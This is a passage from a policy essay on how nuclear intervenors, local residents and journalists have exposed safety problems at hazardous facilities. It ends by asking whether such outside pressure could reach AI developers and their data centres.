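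Intervenors may have achieved more than their lost contentions suggest. B. Paul Cotter, who headed the NRC's panel of licensing judges, assessed their contribution in a 1981 memorandum. *NRC should allow the public to fairly participate in its licensing hearings* (Gilinsky, 2008) quotes one of his points: "Reports subject to public examination are performed with greater care." Cotter was describing an effect on the regulator's own staff. La Porte and Thomas saw a similar effect at Diablo Canyon, where managers looked for faults because they expected questions.

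Others close to the process agreed. Cohen thought the staff took care to make particularly good cases when intervenors were present, and Hansell argued that the prospect of cross-examination had the same effect. In a 1974 case, the chairman of the AEC's appeal board wrote that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial issues the boards had examined.

Hansell gives two examples. At Browns Ferry, persistent intervenors revealed that the design had one room for spreading cables, not two as the company had claimed. A fire that started in that room crippled the plant for months. At the proposed Black Fox plant in Oklahoma, intervenors drew attention to a water permit that would have allowed the plant to discharge radioactive material into a river three miles upstream of a Tulsa suburb's water intake. Anyone could have found either problem by comparing documents, which is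 encouraging for outsiders without access to a site.

Most of this evidence is informed opinion, and some of it comes from people with a stake in the question. Cotter was assessing hearings that his own panel ran, and Hansell was writing for intervenors. Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, drew on his experience of the case over a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, where he thought the State of Nevada's experts were critical to bringing out the key issues.

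Cohen's data on licensing times offer some indirect support. After allowing for the year of application and the other issues in a case, Cohen estimated that cases in which intervenors raised accidents took 11.2 months longer (with a standard error of 3.5 months). The intervenors were losing, since the boards ruled all of those issues generic. Cohen's explanation for the extra time is that the staff and boards were themselves unsure about accidents and looked harder. In the case over Duke Power's Catawba plant in South Carolina, the board rejected the intervenors' argument about emergency cooling, though both the board and the staff showed concern about it. But a plant with real accident problems would attract objections and take longer to review even if the objections had no effect. A longer review also doesn't necessarily make a plant safer.

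### What did intervention cost?

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month's delay to a construction permit cost $3.6 million, about a third of one percent of the cost of the plant. At that rate, a delay of 11.2 months would cost about $40 million. Other estimates put the monthly cost at more than twice that share of the plant's cost.

The industry often blamed licensing delays on deliberate obstruction. Cohen tested this by checking whether cases with procedural disputes, such as claims that a board was biased, took longer. Such disputes arose in 94 percent of the contested cases with well-funded intervenors. Cohen found no such effect, and the estimate was that cases with these disputes took slightly less time. Some delays had nothing to do with outsiders. Nobody contested the Forked River plant in New Jersey, yet the AEC took 26 months just to assemble a licensing board.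 Hansell cites a House committee that in 1981 blamed slow construction on management difficulties, trouble raising money, and mistakes by the companies.

Still, Cohen's estimates are crude, and they do not cover everything opponents could do. Intervenors who won in court could hold up plants they had never contested. One such ruling delayed an uncontested application at Hartsville, Tennessee, by about three months.

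Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire, is the usual example of the damage a long dispute can do. Its owners finished the first reactor in 1986, but the NRC did not license it for full power until March 1990. Neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation, and intervenors argued that nobody could clear the crowded summer beaches in time. A county on Long Island used a similar refusal against the Shoreham plant. Seabrook's lead owner went bankrupt in 1988. Evacuating the beaches was a real safety problem, but the issue also gave opponents a convenient way to keep a finished plant idle.

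Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, argue that intervenors were partly aiming to impose such costs. Both countries had large anti-nuclear movements. American utilities cancelled 134 reactors between 1970 and 1989, more than half of all they had ordered. France only ever cancelled two plants, and came to get more than 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear power.

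Delmas and Heiman attribute the difference to who could influence the decision. In their model, the regulator and the courts have some freedom within the range of policies that Congress will tolerate. After about 1971, public opinion made Congress less friendly to nuclear power and more divided, so judges had more room to rule against the industry. Environmental groups informed Congress about the regulator, the "fire-alarm" role that McCubbins and Schwartz described, and brought lawsuits to raise the industry's costs. Investors could no longer be confident that the rules would stay the same while a plant was being built. In France, ministers set policy, the party system kept parliament compliant, and activists had almost no access to the courts.

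The comparison is good evidence that access to courts can make opposition expensive for a nuclear industry, but Delmas and Heiman acknowledge that construction costs and weak demand for electricity also hurt the American one. Because they compare how the two industries fared rather than the safety of their plants, their work doesn't show whether opposition made American plants safer.

### Did intervenors want safer plants, or no plants?

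Some intervenors wanted no nuclear plants. Hansell's guide treats this as an ordinary aim but warns that litigation alone would probably not achieve it. In one case, a North Carolina group submitted 223 issues, and the board admitted about a dozen. In a 1974 case over the Vermont Yankee plant, the AEC's staff and its advisory committee on safety wanted the company to fill the reactor's containment building with nitrogen to keep hydrogen from forming an explosive mixture in an accident. The company and the intervenors both opposed this.

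However, an intervenor's motive is a poor guide to whether its objection is correct. A group that hopes to stop a project has good reason to look for its worst defects, and the board can check what the group finds. The bigger problem is that such a group has little reason to agree that a defect has been fixed.

Gilinsky responded to the complaint by arguing that opponents had no other forum. Federal law prevents states from regulating nuclear safety, so people with broad objections had to express them as narrow technical arguments in NRC hearings. He considered even those hearings unfair. In his experience, the judges mostly leaned towards applicants, and the NRC's lawyers often opposed the intervenors' right to take part more strongly than the company's lawyers did. He also found it hard to name a plant that frivolous hearings had delayed.

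The expense of taking part put intervenors at a further disadvantage. In the 1970s, full participation in a construction case could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. One group that tried to manage without a lawyer asked the licensing board to accept scientific articles on radiation as established fact. The rules did not allow this, and the group could not present any of the radiation evidence it had collected.

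According to Hansell, as of 1982 the NRC had never refused a power company a licence for a nuclear plant. Companies tended to change or drop applications that the staff opposed, so this record does not prove bias. But intervenors could lose even when they were right. At the Nine Mile Point plant in New York, they argued that energy conservation might remove the need for a new reactor. The board eventually heard the argument and approved the plant anyway. Shortly afterwards, the company delayed construction by a year because demand had fallen unexpectedly.

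### The new rules on hearings

The NRC has long wanted simpler hearings. In 1983 it began moving away from trial-style procedures for licences to use nuclear materials, and in 1989 it made this a rule. It explained that formal procedures were seldom needed for an adequate record and too often led to long, costly cases. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) then revised its hearing procedures more generally. When the agency proposed to cut back cross-examination, the Project on Government Oversight (POGO) objected that intervenors would have to submit written questions, which the presiding officer could decline to ask.

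Pressure for speed has since increased. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to accelerate nuclear licensing, and President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025 through Executive Order 14300. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the deadline for a decision on a new reactor is 18 months, down from 25 under the act. *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), an article by the law firm Orrick, repeats the industry's old complaint that hearings have at times dragged on over issues with little effect on safety.

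The NRC published a proposal, NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), on March 3, 2026. The rule is now final. The agency announced it on October 30, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), and it took effect on December 3 for hearing opportunities that open from that date. The NRC now sorts cases into three tracks, which Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an article for investors, describes in detail:

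| Track | Typical case | Time to request a hearing | Target for finishing, from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactor without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Some increases in a plant's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

Hearings used to start only after the staff had finished their technical review. They now start as soon as the board admits a contention, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party intends to seek a ruling without a hearing. Boards can extend their decision deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances. Oral hearings are no longer the default, the staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, and the parties generally do not have to disclose internal text and voice messages.

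The tests for standing and for admitting contentions stay the same, as do the safety standards. After public comment, the NRC dropped its proposals to split standing and contentions into separate rounds and to make petitioners submit more of their evidence at the start. People without lawyers can still represent themselves.

An earlier hearing could help intervenors because they may reach the NRC staff before the staff have decided. But a standard case should finish in about nine months, and the NRC has up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor, so a board might rule before the staff complete their safety report. Intervenors would then have to contest the application without the report and try to add a contention later if it revealed a problem. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments*, which supports keeping hearings open to the public, urges boards to apply strict tests to contentions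 that arrive after the record closes.

The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the shorter deadlines to require more effort earlier in a case. This will be hardest for groups that must find an expert and raise the money to pay one. The NRC expects the rule to reduce what applicants, petitioners and the agency together spend on contested cases from $59.9 million to $46.5 million a year. It expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests and about a third of those to reach an evidentiary hearing.

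## What can the neighbours of a hazardous site achieve, and does AI have neighbours?

An intervenor's formal role usually ends when the licensing case does, but the people who live near a plant may stay there for decades. They can remember what the company promised ten years ago, and they have a strong reason to check whether it was done, because an accident would harm them first. The owner often needs their consent as well. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023), on new reactors, points out that a project is especially vulnerable to opposition during siting. It also treats local consent as necessary throughout a plant's life, partly because the town may end up storing the spent fuel.

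Neighbours don't always use this leverage. If a plant is the largest employer and taxpayer in the area, people whose wages or schools depend on it may prefer not to ask questions.

### Stopping a plant

The clearest case of local power in American nuclear history is Shoreham, a reactor that the Long Island Lighting Company built about 60 miles east of Manhattan. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to join the planning. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. The company wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic, but a state court held that the company had no authority to do police work.

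The plant had cost more than $5 billion by 1989, when the company agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar and recover much of the cost from its customers. The NRC still granted a full-power licence that April, but the reactor never ran commercially.

This removed the danger to Suffolk County's residents, but it did not make any reactor safer. The county had decided that no evacuation plan would be good enough, so the company could not win it over with a better one. A refusal improves safety only if the people refusing would accept a better design, can recognize one, and can check later that the company kept its word. Other utilities may have taken more care after Shoreham, or they may have become more reluctant to build. Neighbours also usually have the least power to refuse once a plant is running, when they start living with the risk.

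### Watching a plant that stays open

Some communities have a permanent body to monitor a site. The three below differ in who sits on them, who funds them, and how much they get to see.

| | Prince William Sound citizens' council, Alaska | Local information commissions, France | Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 1990 contract with the pipeline company, backed by federal law | National law of 2006 | 1988 decision by the state utility regulator, later state law |
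| Members | Nominees of fishing, tourism, Native and environmental groups, and of towns | Local politicians (at least half), environmental groups, unions, experts | Three nuclear specialists |
| Funding | The pipeline company | Mainly national and local government | A charge on electricity customers |
| Access | Spill plans, emergency drills, its own research | Documents from the operator and regulator, some site visits | Regular visits inside the plant |
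| Formal power | Advice only | Advice only | Advice, which the company must answer every year |

The Alaskan council exists because the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. In the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, Congress noted that many people believed complacency in the industry and among the officials monitoring it had contributed to the spill. Congress's remedy was to involve local citizens, as the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland already did. La Porte similarly argues that outsiders help an organization stay careful after years without an accident.

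The council's funding is unusually secure, even though it comes from a company the council criticizes. According to the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *About the Council*, its contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the pipeline and the Valdez terminal, lasts as long as oil flows. The Act set the payment at up to $2 million a year, rising with local prices. If the contract lapsed, the Act would still require a citizens' council, and the companies' spill plans would stay approved only while they funded it. In return, the Act bars a council from suing over anything except a contract.

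Alyeska employees brought the council their worries about the terminal, and the council hired a lawyer, Billie Pirner Garde, to investigate. Her 2023 report, *Assessment of Risks and Safety Culture at Alyeska's Valdez Marine Terminal*, concluded that the risk there was unacceptable. Like the quality managers at Diablo Canyon, the staff already knew about the problems and needed somewhere to take them.

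It is harder to say how much safer the council has made the Sound. No tanker has had a comparable spill there since 1989, but the same Act phased out single-hull tankers. The council's own history, *Then and Now*, covers changes in the law, spill prevention and the terminal, but self-reported achievements are weak evidence. Congress hoped to set up similar programmes at other major oil terminals, and Steiner (1994) took up a proposal for a national network, but the Act still provides for only two councils, both in Alaska.

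The Diablo Canyon committee has more access to its plant. The California Public Utilities Commission created it in a settlement over how much customers would pay for the plant's power, according to the commission's *Resolution E-5399* (2025). The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state Energy Commission each appoint one member. Members receive $270 an hour on top of a retainer, so they do not have the money troubles that hampered intervenors. During three days of meetings at the plant in March 2023, a member and two consultants met the site vice-president and the NRC's senior inspector and reviewed an emergency exercise (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023, *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP*).

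Residents can use the committee to get technical questions answered. In May 2024 a scientist, Peter Bird, wrote to it with concerns about earthquakes. By October, Pacific Gas and Electric was due to present its evaluation of those concerns at a public meeting, according to an agenda posted by the local opposition group Mothers for Peace. The company had to address Bird's argument but did not have to change the plant.

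The committee's rules exclude anyone who has supported or opposed the company as a witness or intervenor in proceedings about the plant. This keeps out partisans, but also many of the people who know the plant's disputes best. Long service can also raise concerns. When a member who first joined in 2007 sought another term in 2025, two members of the public objected, partly because they thought he appeared to lack objectivity.

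The French commissions are closer to town meetings. They can question the operator and hire outside experts. The one at Fessenheim, near the German border, hired scientists critical of the nuclear industry to examine the reactors' ten-yearly safety reviews. But local politicians hold at least half the seats, and local budgets may depend on taxes from the plant. The commissions have clearly made information easier to get, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how operators run reactors.

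### What happened when factories had to publish their pollution

Three local bodies are too few for statistics. The US Toxics Release Inventory allows a better test, because thousands of factories had to start disclosing their chemical releases at the same time. Congress created it in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. Manufacturers with at least ten employees that handled more than a set amount of any one of about 300 chemicals had to report each year how much they released to air, water and land, and how much they sent elsewhere for disposal. The law only made these figures public, plant by plant, starting in 1989, and did not limit the releases.

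Researchers first looked at share prices. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

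In *Exercising Property Rights to Pollute* (1999), Hamilton compared places where plants released cancer-causing chemicals into the air. Plants cut emissions more where those emissions were expected to cause more cancers and where more residents voted. This fits the idea that companies respond to neighbours who might act against pollution, as well as to investors.

Between 1988 and 1999, reported national releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by nearly half. However, companies usually estimate their own figures, and a figure can fall without any change in the pollution. Suppose the reporting threshold for a solvent is 10,000 pounds used per year. A plant that uses 10,100 pounds and releases half of it reports 5,050 pounds. If it uses 9,900 pounds the next year and still releases half, it reports nothing, though it released only 100 pounds less. Bennear (2008), in *What Do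 We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, traced some of the largest reported cuts in waste to plants that had reclassified their recycling so that they no longer had to report it.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. Large reported drops did not always appear in the monitor readings. Other pollution rules also tightened during these years, and there are no figures from before the inventory to show the earlier trend.

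Disclosure probably did reduce pollution, though by less than the headline figure. It helped that residents could compare a factory's reported pollution with the previous year's or with another factory's, and that somebody could sometimes check the number with an instrument. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

### The people who live beside data centres

AI has neighbours in the ordinary sense. Developers train and run their models in data centres, and the people nearby increasingly do not want them. In a May 2026 poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area, and 48 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

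Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, counted at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. In the second quarter, the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

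Some of those projects were only delayed, and a company may still build them or move them to another town, so outright cancellations are a better measure of what neighbours can achieve. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports figures from the research firm Relae showing that community pushback ended 16 projects from July to September 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

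Voters have been even more one-sided. By mid-November they had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes an Arkansas county that has banned new data centres through 2031 because water is short, although nobody had proposed one there.

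Local power has limits here too. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its data centre ban after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

### Has any of this touched model safety?

The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects* reports that residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland. The ballot measures that Data Center Watch describes cover zoning, voter approval of new projects, energy and water use, noise, and financial guarantees tied to tax breaks. None of these issues involves how a developer tests a model, protects it from theft or decides to release it. The campaigns come closest to these questions when they demand openness, because some local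 officials have had to sign non-disclosure agreements about projects, but the information kept secret is mostly contract terms and tax incentives.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of AI is part of the motive for opposing data centres. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, reports a University of Virginia survey in which opposition to data centres exceeded opposition to nuclear plants. The survey linked this opposition to anxiety about AI and distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* concludes that bills and noise explain the protests and anti-AI feeling does not. The answer may matter less than it seems, because a resident who fears AI still has to persuade a planning board whose powers cover things like land use, noise and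 water.

A town could offer a permit in return for, say, prompt reports of security incidents, but its bargaining position would be weak. The company that owns the building may rent it to several customers, the model may come from somewhere else, and another town may ask for less. Blocking enough data centres could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, which some people would welcome on safety grounds. As at Shoreham, though, this would only limit the amount of the technology. It would not make the models that companies still build any safer.

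### Harm without an address

People who live near a data centre are exposed to its noise, but the model inside it poses no more danger to them than to anyone else. A developer can train a model in one state and run copies in several countries, and whoever misuses it may be on a different continent from the victims.

This makes organizing much harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hazard has an expected cost of $1 billion. If the cost falls on a town of 10,000 people, each has $100,000 at stake, which is enough to justify attending many meetings. If it is spread over 300 million people, each has about $3.33 at stake, which is too little for almost anyone to read a system card. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot to lose organize more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little, even when the large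 group loses more in total.

The other sources of leverage weaken for the same reason. An American court may rule that people have no standing to sue over a harm they share equally with everyone else. A company does not need a town's consent to release a model, and there is no site for residents to keep track of for forty years.

Hospitals, banks and the volunteers who maintain widely used software are probably the nearest thing an AI model has to neighbours. They would suffer more than most from a model that is good at breaking into computers, and they employ or include people who understand the danger. But they are scattered, and a developer does not need a permit from them. Even if a hospital refuses to buy a model, an attacker can still use that model against it.

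## How do journalists find safety failures, and does publicity change conduct?

When each person bears only a small share of a danger, few have reason to investigate it, but one newspaper can investigate for all of them. Journalists lack an intervenor's right to documents and a town's power to refuse a permit, but they have uncovered serious safety failures, usually with help from insiders. Publicity seems to make companies more careful mainly where workers, customers or officials can act on the news.

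### From a tip to a story

Reporters often learn of a hazard from a worried employee, contractor or official, because they cannot walk into a chemical plant and inspect it, and most could not judge what they saw there. The source may be mistaken or have a grudge, so the reporter looks for records that support the tip, such as inspection reports, accident data, internal documents, or sworn statements like those the quality managers gave about Diablo Canyon. Independent engineers can explain what the records mean, and the company gets a chance to reply before the story runs. If other news outlets repeat the story, officials will find it harder to ignore.

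In *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution*, Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found that factories released less toxic pollution after their states adopted or strengthened freedom of information laws, which let anyone request government files. Stronger laws were associated with more requests to state environmental agencies, and more requests with lower emissions. The researchers also compared factories on either side of state borders, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the drop. But journalists file only some of the requests, so the whole effect can't be attributed to them.

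Sometimes an outside group gathers the initial information for journalists. *Impacts of Information Subsidies and Community Structure on Local Press Coverage* (1995) examined 373 daily newspapers in the Midwest after an environmental group sent some of them a press kit on industrial toxins. The kit seems to have led papers to cover the subject, mostly by prompting editors to assign local staff to it.

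### Bhopal: a warning two years early

In 1981 Mohammad Ashraf, who worked at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, warned a journalist friend, Rajkumar Keswani, about poor maintenance there, which he thought could cause a leak of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas. That December Ashraf died after inhaling another gas, phosgene, in an accident at the plant, according to Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rajkumar Keswani, Journalist Who Predicted Bhopal, Dies of Covid*.

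According to The Leaflet's *Rajkumar Keswani's warning about a gas tragedy in Bhopal*, Keswani investigated for nine months and published three articles in 1982 in *Rapat*, a local Hindi weekly. He repeated the warning in another newspaper, *Jansatta*, under a headline that described Bhopal as being on the edge of a volcano. He also wrote to Arjun Singh, the state's chief minister. According to NDTV, Singh ignored the letters and assured the state assembly that he had inspected the plant himself and all was well.

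Union Carbide already knew much of this. In 1982, experts it sent from the United States found 61 potential hazards at the plant, 30 of them major (Tehelka's *The Night Bhopal Was Poisoned In Its Sleep* (2008)). Between 1981 and 1984, smaller leaks killed or hospitalized workers and residents on three occasions. By 1984 the plant's warning siren was out of use.

Methyl isocyanate escaped on the night of December 2, 1984. Officials estimate that it killed 3,787 people and injured 571,478, while unofficial counts of the dead exceed 8,000 (The Sunday Guardian's *Scribe who alerted about Bhopal gas leak, dies of Covid*). Keswani lived a couple of kilometres from the plant. In Outlook India's *Every Breath A Stranglehold*, he recalled phoning the police and hearing the man who answered gasp for breath. He told his family to hold wet handkerchiefs over their noses, and they escaped. Most people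 in the streets did not know what to do or which way to go. If officials had heeded his articles and prepared the city, they might have saved lives even without repairing the plant.

Keswani had an informed source, took his time, and identified the right danger two years in advance. His warnings failed because the people who could have forced Union Carbide to act chose to reassure the public instead. A local weekly's readers had little power over a multinational company, especially when their own government was defending it.

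Hindsight makes the case look clearer than it was. People remember Keswani because he was right, and nobody has counted the articles that predicted disasters that never happened. Perrow made a similar point about the warning the NRC failed to pass on before Three Mile Island. But the chief minister had less excuse than the NRC, since people had already died at the Bhopal plant and he could have asked the company for its own list of hazards.

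### What The Seattle Times knew about the 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could swivel the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the aircraft was close to stalling. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots pulled the nose up more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the sea.

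Engineers then told Dominic Gates, who covered aerospace for The Seattle Times, about the safety analysis of MCAS that Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb* reprints the resulting stories. The engineers pointed to several flaws in the analysis:

- It gave 0.6 degrees as the most that MCAS could move the tail, but the version in service could move it 2.5 degrees.
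- It overlooked that MCAS reset whenever the pilot responded and could then push again. The tail could move just under 5 degrees in all, so two uncorrected pushes were enough to reach the limit.
- It rated a failure during an extreme manoeuvre as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". Even a hazardous rating normally calls for two separate sensors, and MCAS used one.

Gates published the story a week after a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The order of events shows how much the newspaper knew beforehand:

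| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes. Boeing later gives airlines details of MCAS for the first time |
| March 6, 2019 | Having talked to the engineers, the newspaper sends the specifics to Boeing and the FAA and asks for a response |
| March 10 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes |
| March 11 | Boeing outlines a software fix |
| March 13 | The FAA grounds the aircraft |
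| March 15 and 16 | The FAA, then Boeing, reply to the newspaper |
| March 17 | The newspaper publishes the story |

The newspaper knew about serious flaws in the safety analysis while the aircraft was still carrying passengers, and Boeing and the FAA knew the newspaper had learned of them. The newspaper could not have known that another aircraft was about to crash. Publishing on March 6 would have given the FAA four days to act on the word of anonymous engineers. The FAA had let the aircraft fly for more than four months after the Lion Air crash, so it probably would not have grounded the aircraft that quickly.

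The story did not cause the grounding, which the FAA had ordered four days earlier because the two flights had followed similar paths. Boeing had also been working on the software since soon after the first crash. The reporting mainly explained how the FAA had come to approve the design. FAA managers had pressed their own engineers to hand more of the safety work to Boeing and to approve the results quickly. Gates and Mike Baker reported in May that Boeing had removed a senior engineer from the programme after he insisted on stricter tests of the system for putting out engine fires.

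Other news organizations quickly took up the findings. The New York Times' *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis* drew on accounts from more than a dozen current and former FAA and Boeing employees, who said the FAA had handed Boeing nearly complete control. Congress opened its own inquiry.

The newspaper would have had trouble finding the story before anyone died. FAA engineers had seen only the 0.6-degree figure until Boeing gave airlines the larger one after the Lion Air crash. The flight data also came from that crash, and showed that readings from the aircraft's two sensors had differed by about 20 degrees while the plane was still on the ground. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer, told Gates that Boeing could have designed MCAS to compare the two readings.

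### How often do journalists get there first?

Researchers have no good count of who discovers safety failures, but they have one for corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed each fraud. Employees were first in 17 percent of cases, the media in 13 percent, and regulators outside the financial markets in 13 percent. Auditors were first in 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial markets, in 7 percent.

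The media's share rises to 24 percent when frauds are weighted by the size of their fines and settlements. Reporters have more to gain from exposing fraud at a famous company than at an obscure one, and Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who broke fraud stories tended to move to better jobs. But of the employees named as whistleblowers, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. An insider can avoid some of that risk by going to a reporter and letting the reporter take the credit.

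This also makes the media's share hard to measure. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when a story cited no particular source, named or anonymous. By that rule, the engineers would get credit for discovering the flaws in Boeing's safety analysis. The researchers also acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the people who got the credit. Fraud also differs from unsafe equipment because investors can sometimes detect it in published accounts, which would not reveal a badly designed sensor.

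### Does bad publicity make other companies more careful?

The best evidence comes from a change in how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator of workplace safety, publicized its inspections. In 2009 it began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to fines above a threshold, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. OSHA did not announce the threshold. A company with $41,000 in fines was probably much like one with $39,000, but it was far more likely to be covered in the newspaper.

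Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's rule of issuing press releases for fines above a threshold to test whether publicity about one workplace changed conduct at others. He looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres of the fined company. According to a 2017 draft, inspectors found an average of 2.36 violations where the original fine was just below the threshold, and about 0.45 fewer where it was just above. OSHA did not follow its rule closely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, or a 73 percent reduction.

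Serious accidents fell too. Inspections prompted by a death or by an accident that hospitalized at least three workers were 47 percent less common near companies just above the threshold. This result is less certain because such accidents are rare.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. In the 2017 draft, which counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, the number was 40 or more. The figure depends on how far the effect spreads, but either one would mean that publicity takes far less effort than inspections to achieve the same effect.

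Johnson tested in several ways whether managers were reacting to the threat of an inspection rather than to the publicity. If managers were using press releases to learn what inspectors cared about, they should mainly have corrected the kinds of violation the releases described, but other violations fell at least as much. Companies that OSHA had named also improved more than companies with nearly identical fines and no press release, though this comparison was small. Johnson, Levine and Toffel found in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (2017) that ordinary OSHA inspections had no statistically significant effect on injuries at other firms nearby.

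The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself was unionized. Johnson attributes this to workers using the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. But unions can also complain to OSHA, so some of the effect may still come through the regulator. Customers can apply pressure too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about the company, according to the Sanford School of Public Policy.

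This mechanism might work at AI developers even without unions, since their researchers are in demand and can threaten to leave. But OSHA gave newspapers the results of an official inspection with each violation listed, which reporters rarely have. Johnson's study is therefore strong evidence for publicizing what an inspector has found, but weaker evidence about reporters who have to find the violations themselves.

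### What happens when a newspaper closes?

Closures of local newspapers help test the effect of ordinary reporting. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied 33 closures of daily papers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 facilities of publicly traded companies. They compared these with facilities in the same state that had not lost a paper. Over the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent.

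Newspaper closures might have had no effect, because local papers depend on advertising and on readers who may work for the companies they cover. Earlier research had also found that these papers give local firms flattering coverage.

The 1.1 percent increase in violations and the 15.2 percent increase in penalties could both result from a small rise in the number of facilities committing violations. The average facility has only 0.16 violations a year, so most have none. The researchers measured changes in the logarithm of one plus the number of violations or dollars of penalties, and on that scale, going from no penalty to a typical $15,000 fine is an enormous percentage increase. If one or two more facilities in every hundred commit a single violation each year and pay a fine of that size, this alone produces figures close to both percentages. The results therefore fit an increase of roughly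 a tenth in the number of violations, which is still substantial, even if violations did not become more serious, as the researchers suggest they did.

A struggling local economy might force a newspaper to close and also lead factories to neglect safety. To check this, Heese and colleagues looked at newspaper closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from papers. Violations rose after those closures too. The effect was concentrated at larger and more prominent companies, and in places with few other papers.

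OSHA did not inspect more often after a newspaper closed, so more policing does not seem to explain the rise in violations. The data include only violations that regulators caught, so if newspapers had also been helping regulators catch them, the true increase was larger than the measured one.

Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* describes a 2018 study in which the economist Pamela Campa found a similar pattern in pollution. Using the Toxics Release Inventory for 1996 to 2009, Campa found that plants with more newspapers nearby reported lower emissions, but only in industries that make consumer goods. When newspapers covered the emissions of such plants, the plants cut them by 29 percent compared with plants that got no coverage. Pressure from customers is a plausible explanation, since shoppers can avoid a brand of paint but have probably never heard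 of the company that makes its ingredients. As with other results from the inventory, though, part of the drop may reflect changes in what plants reported rather than in what they released.

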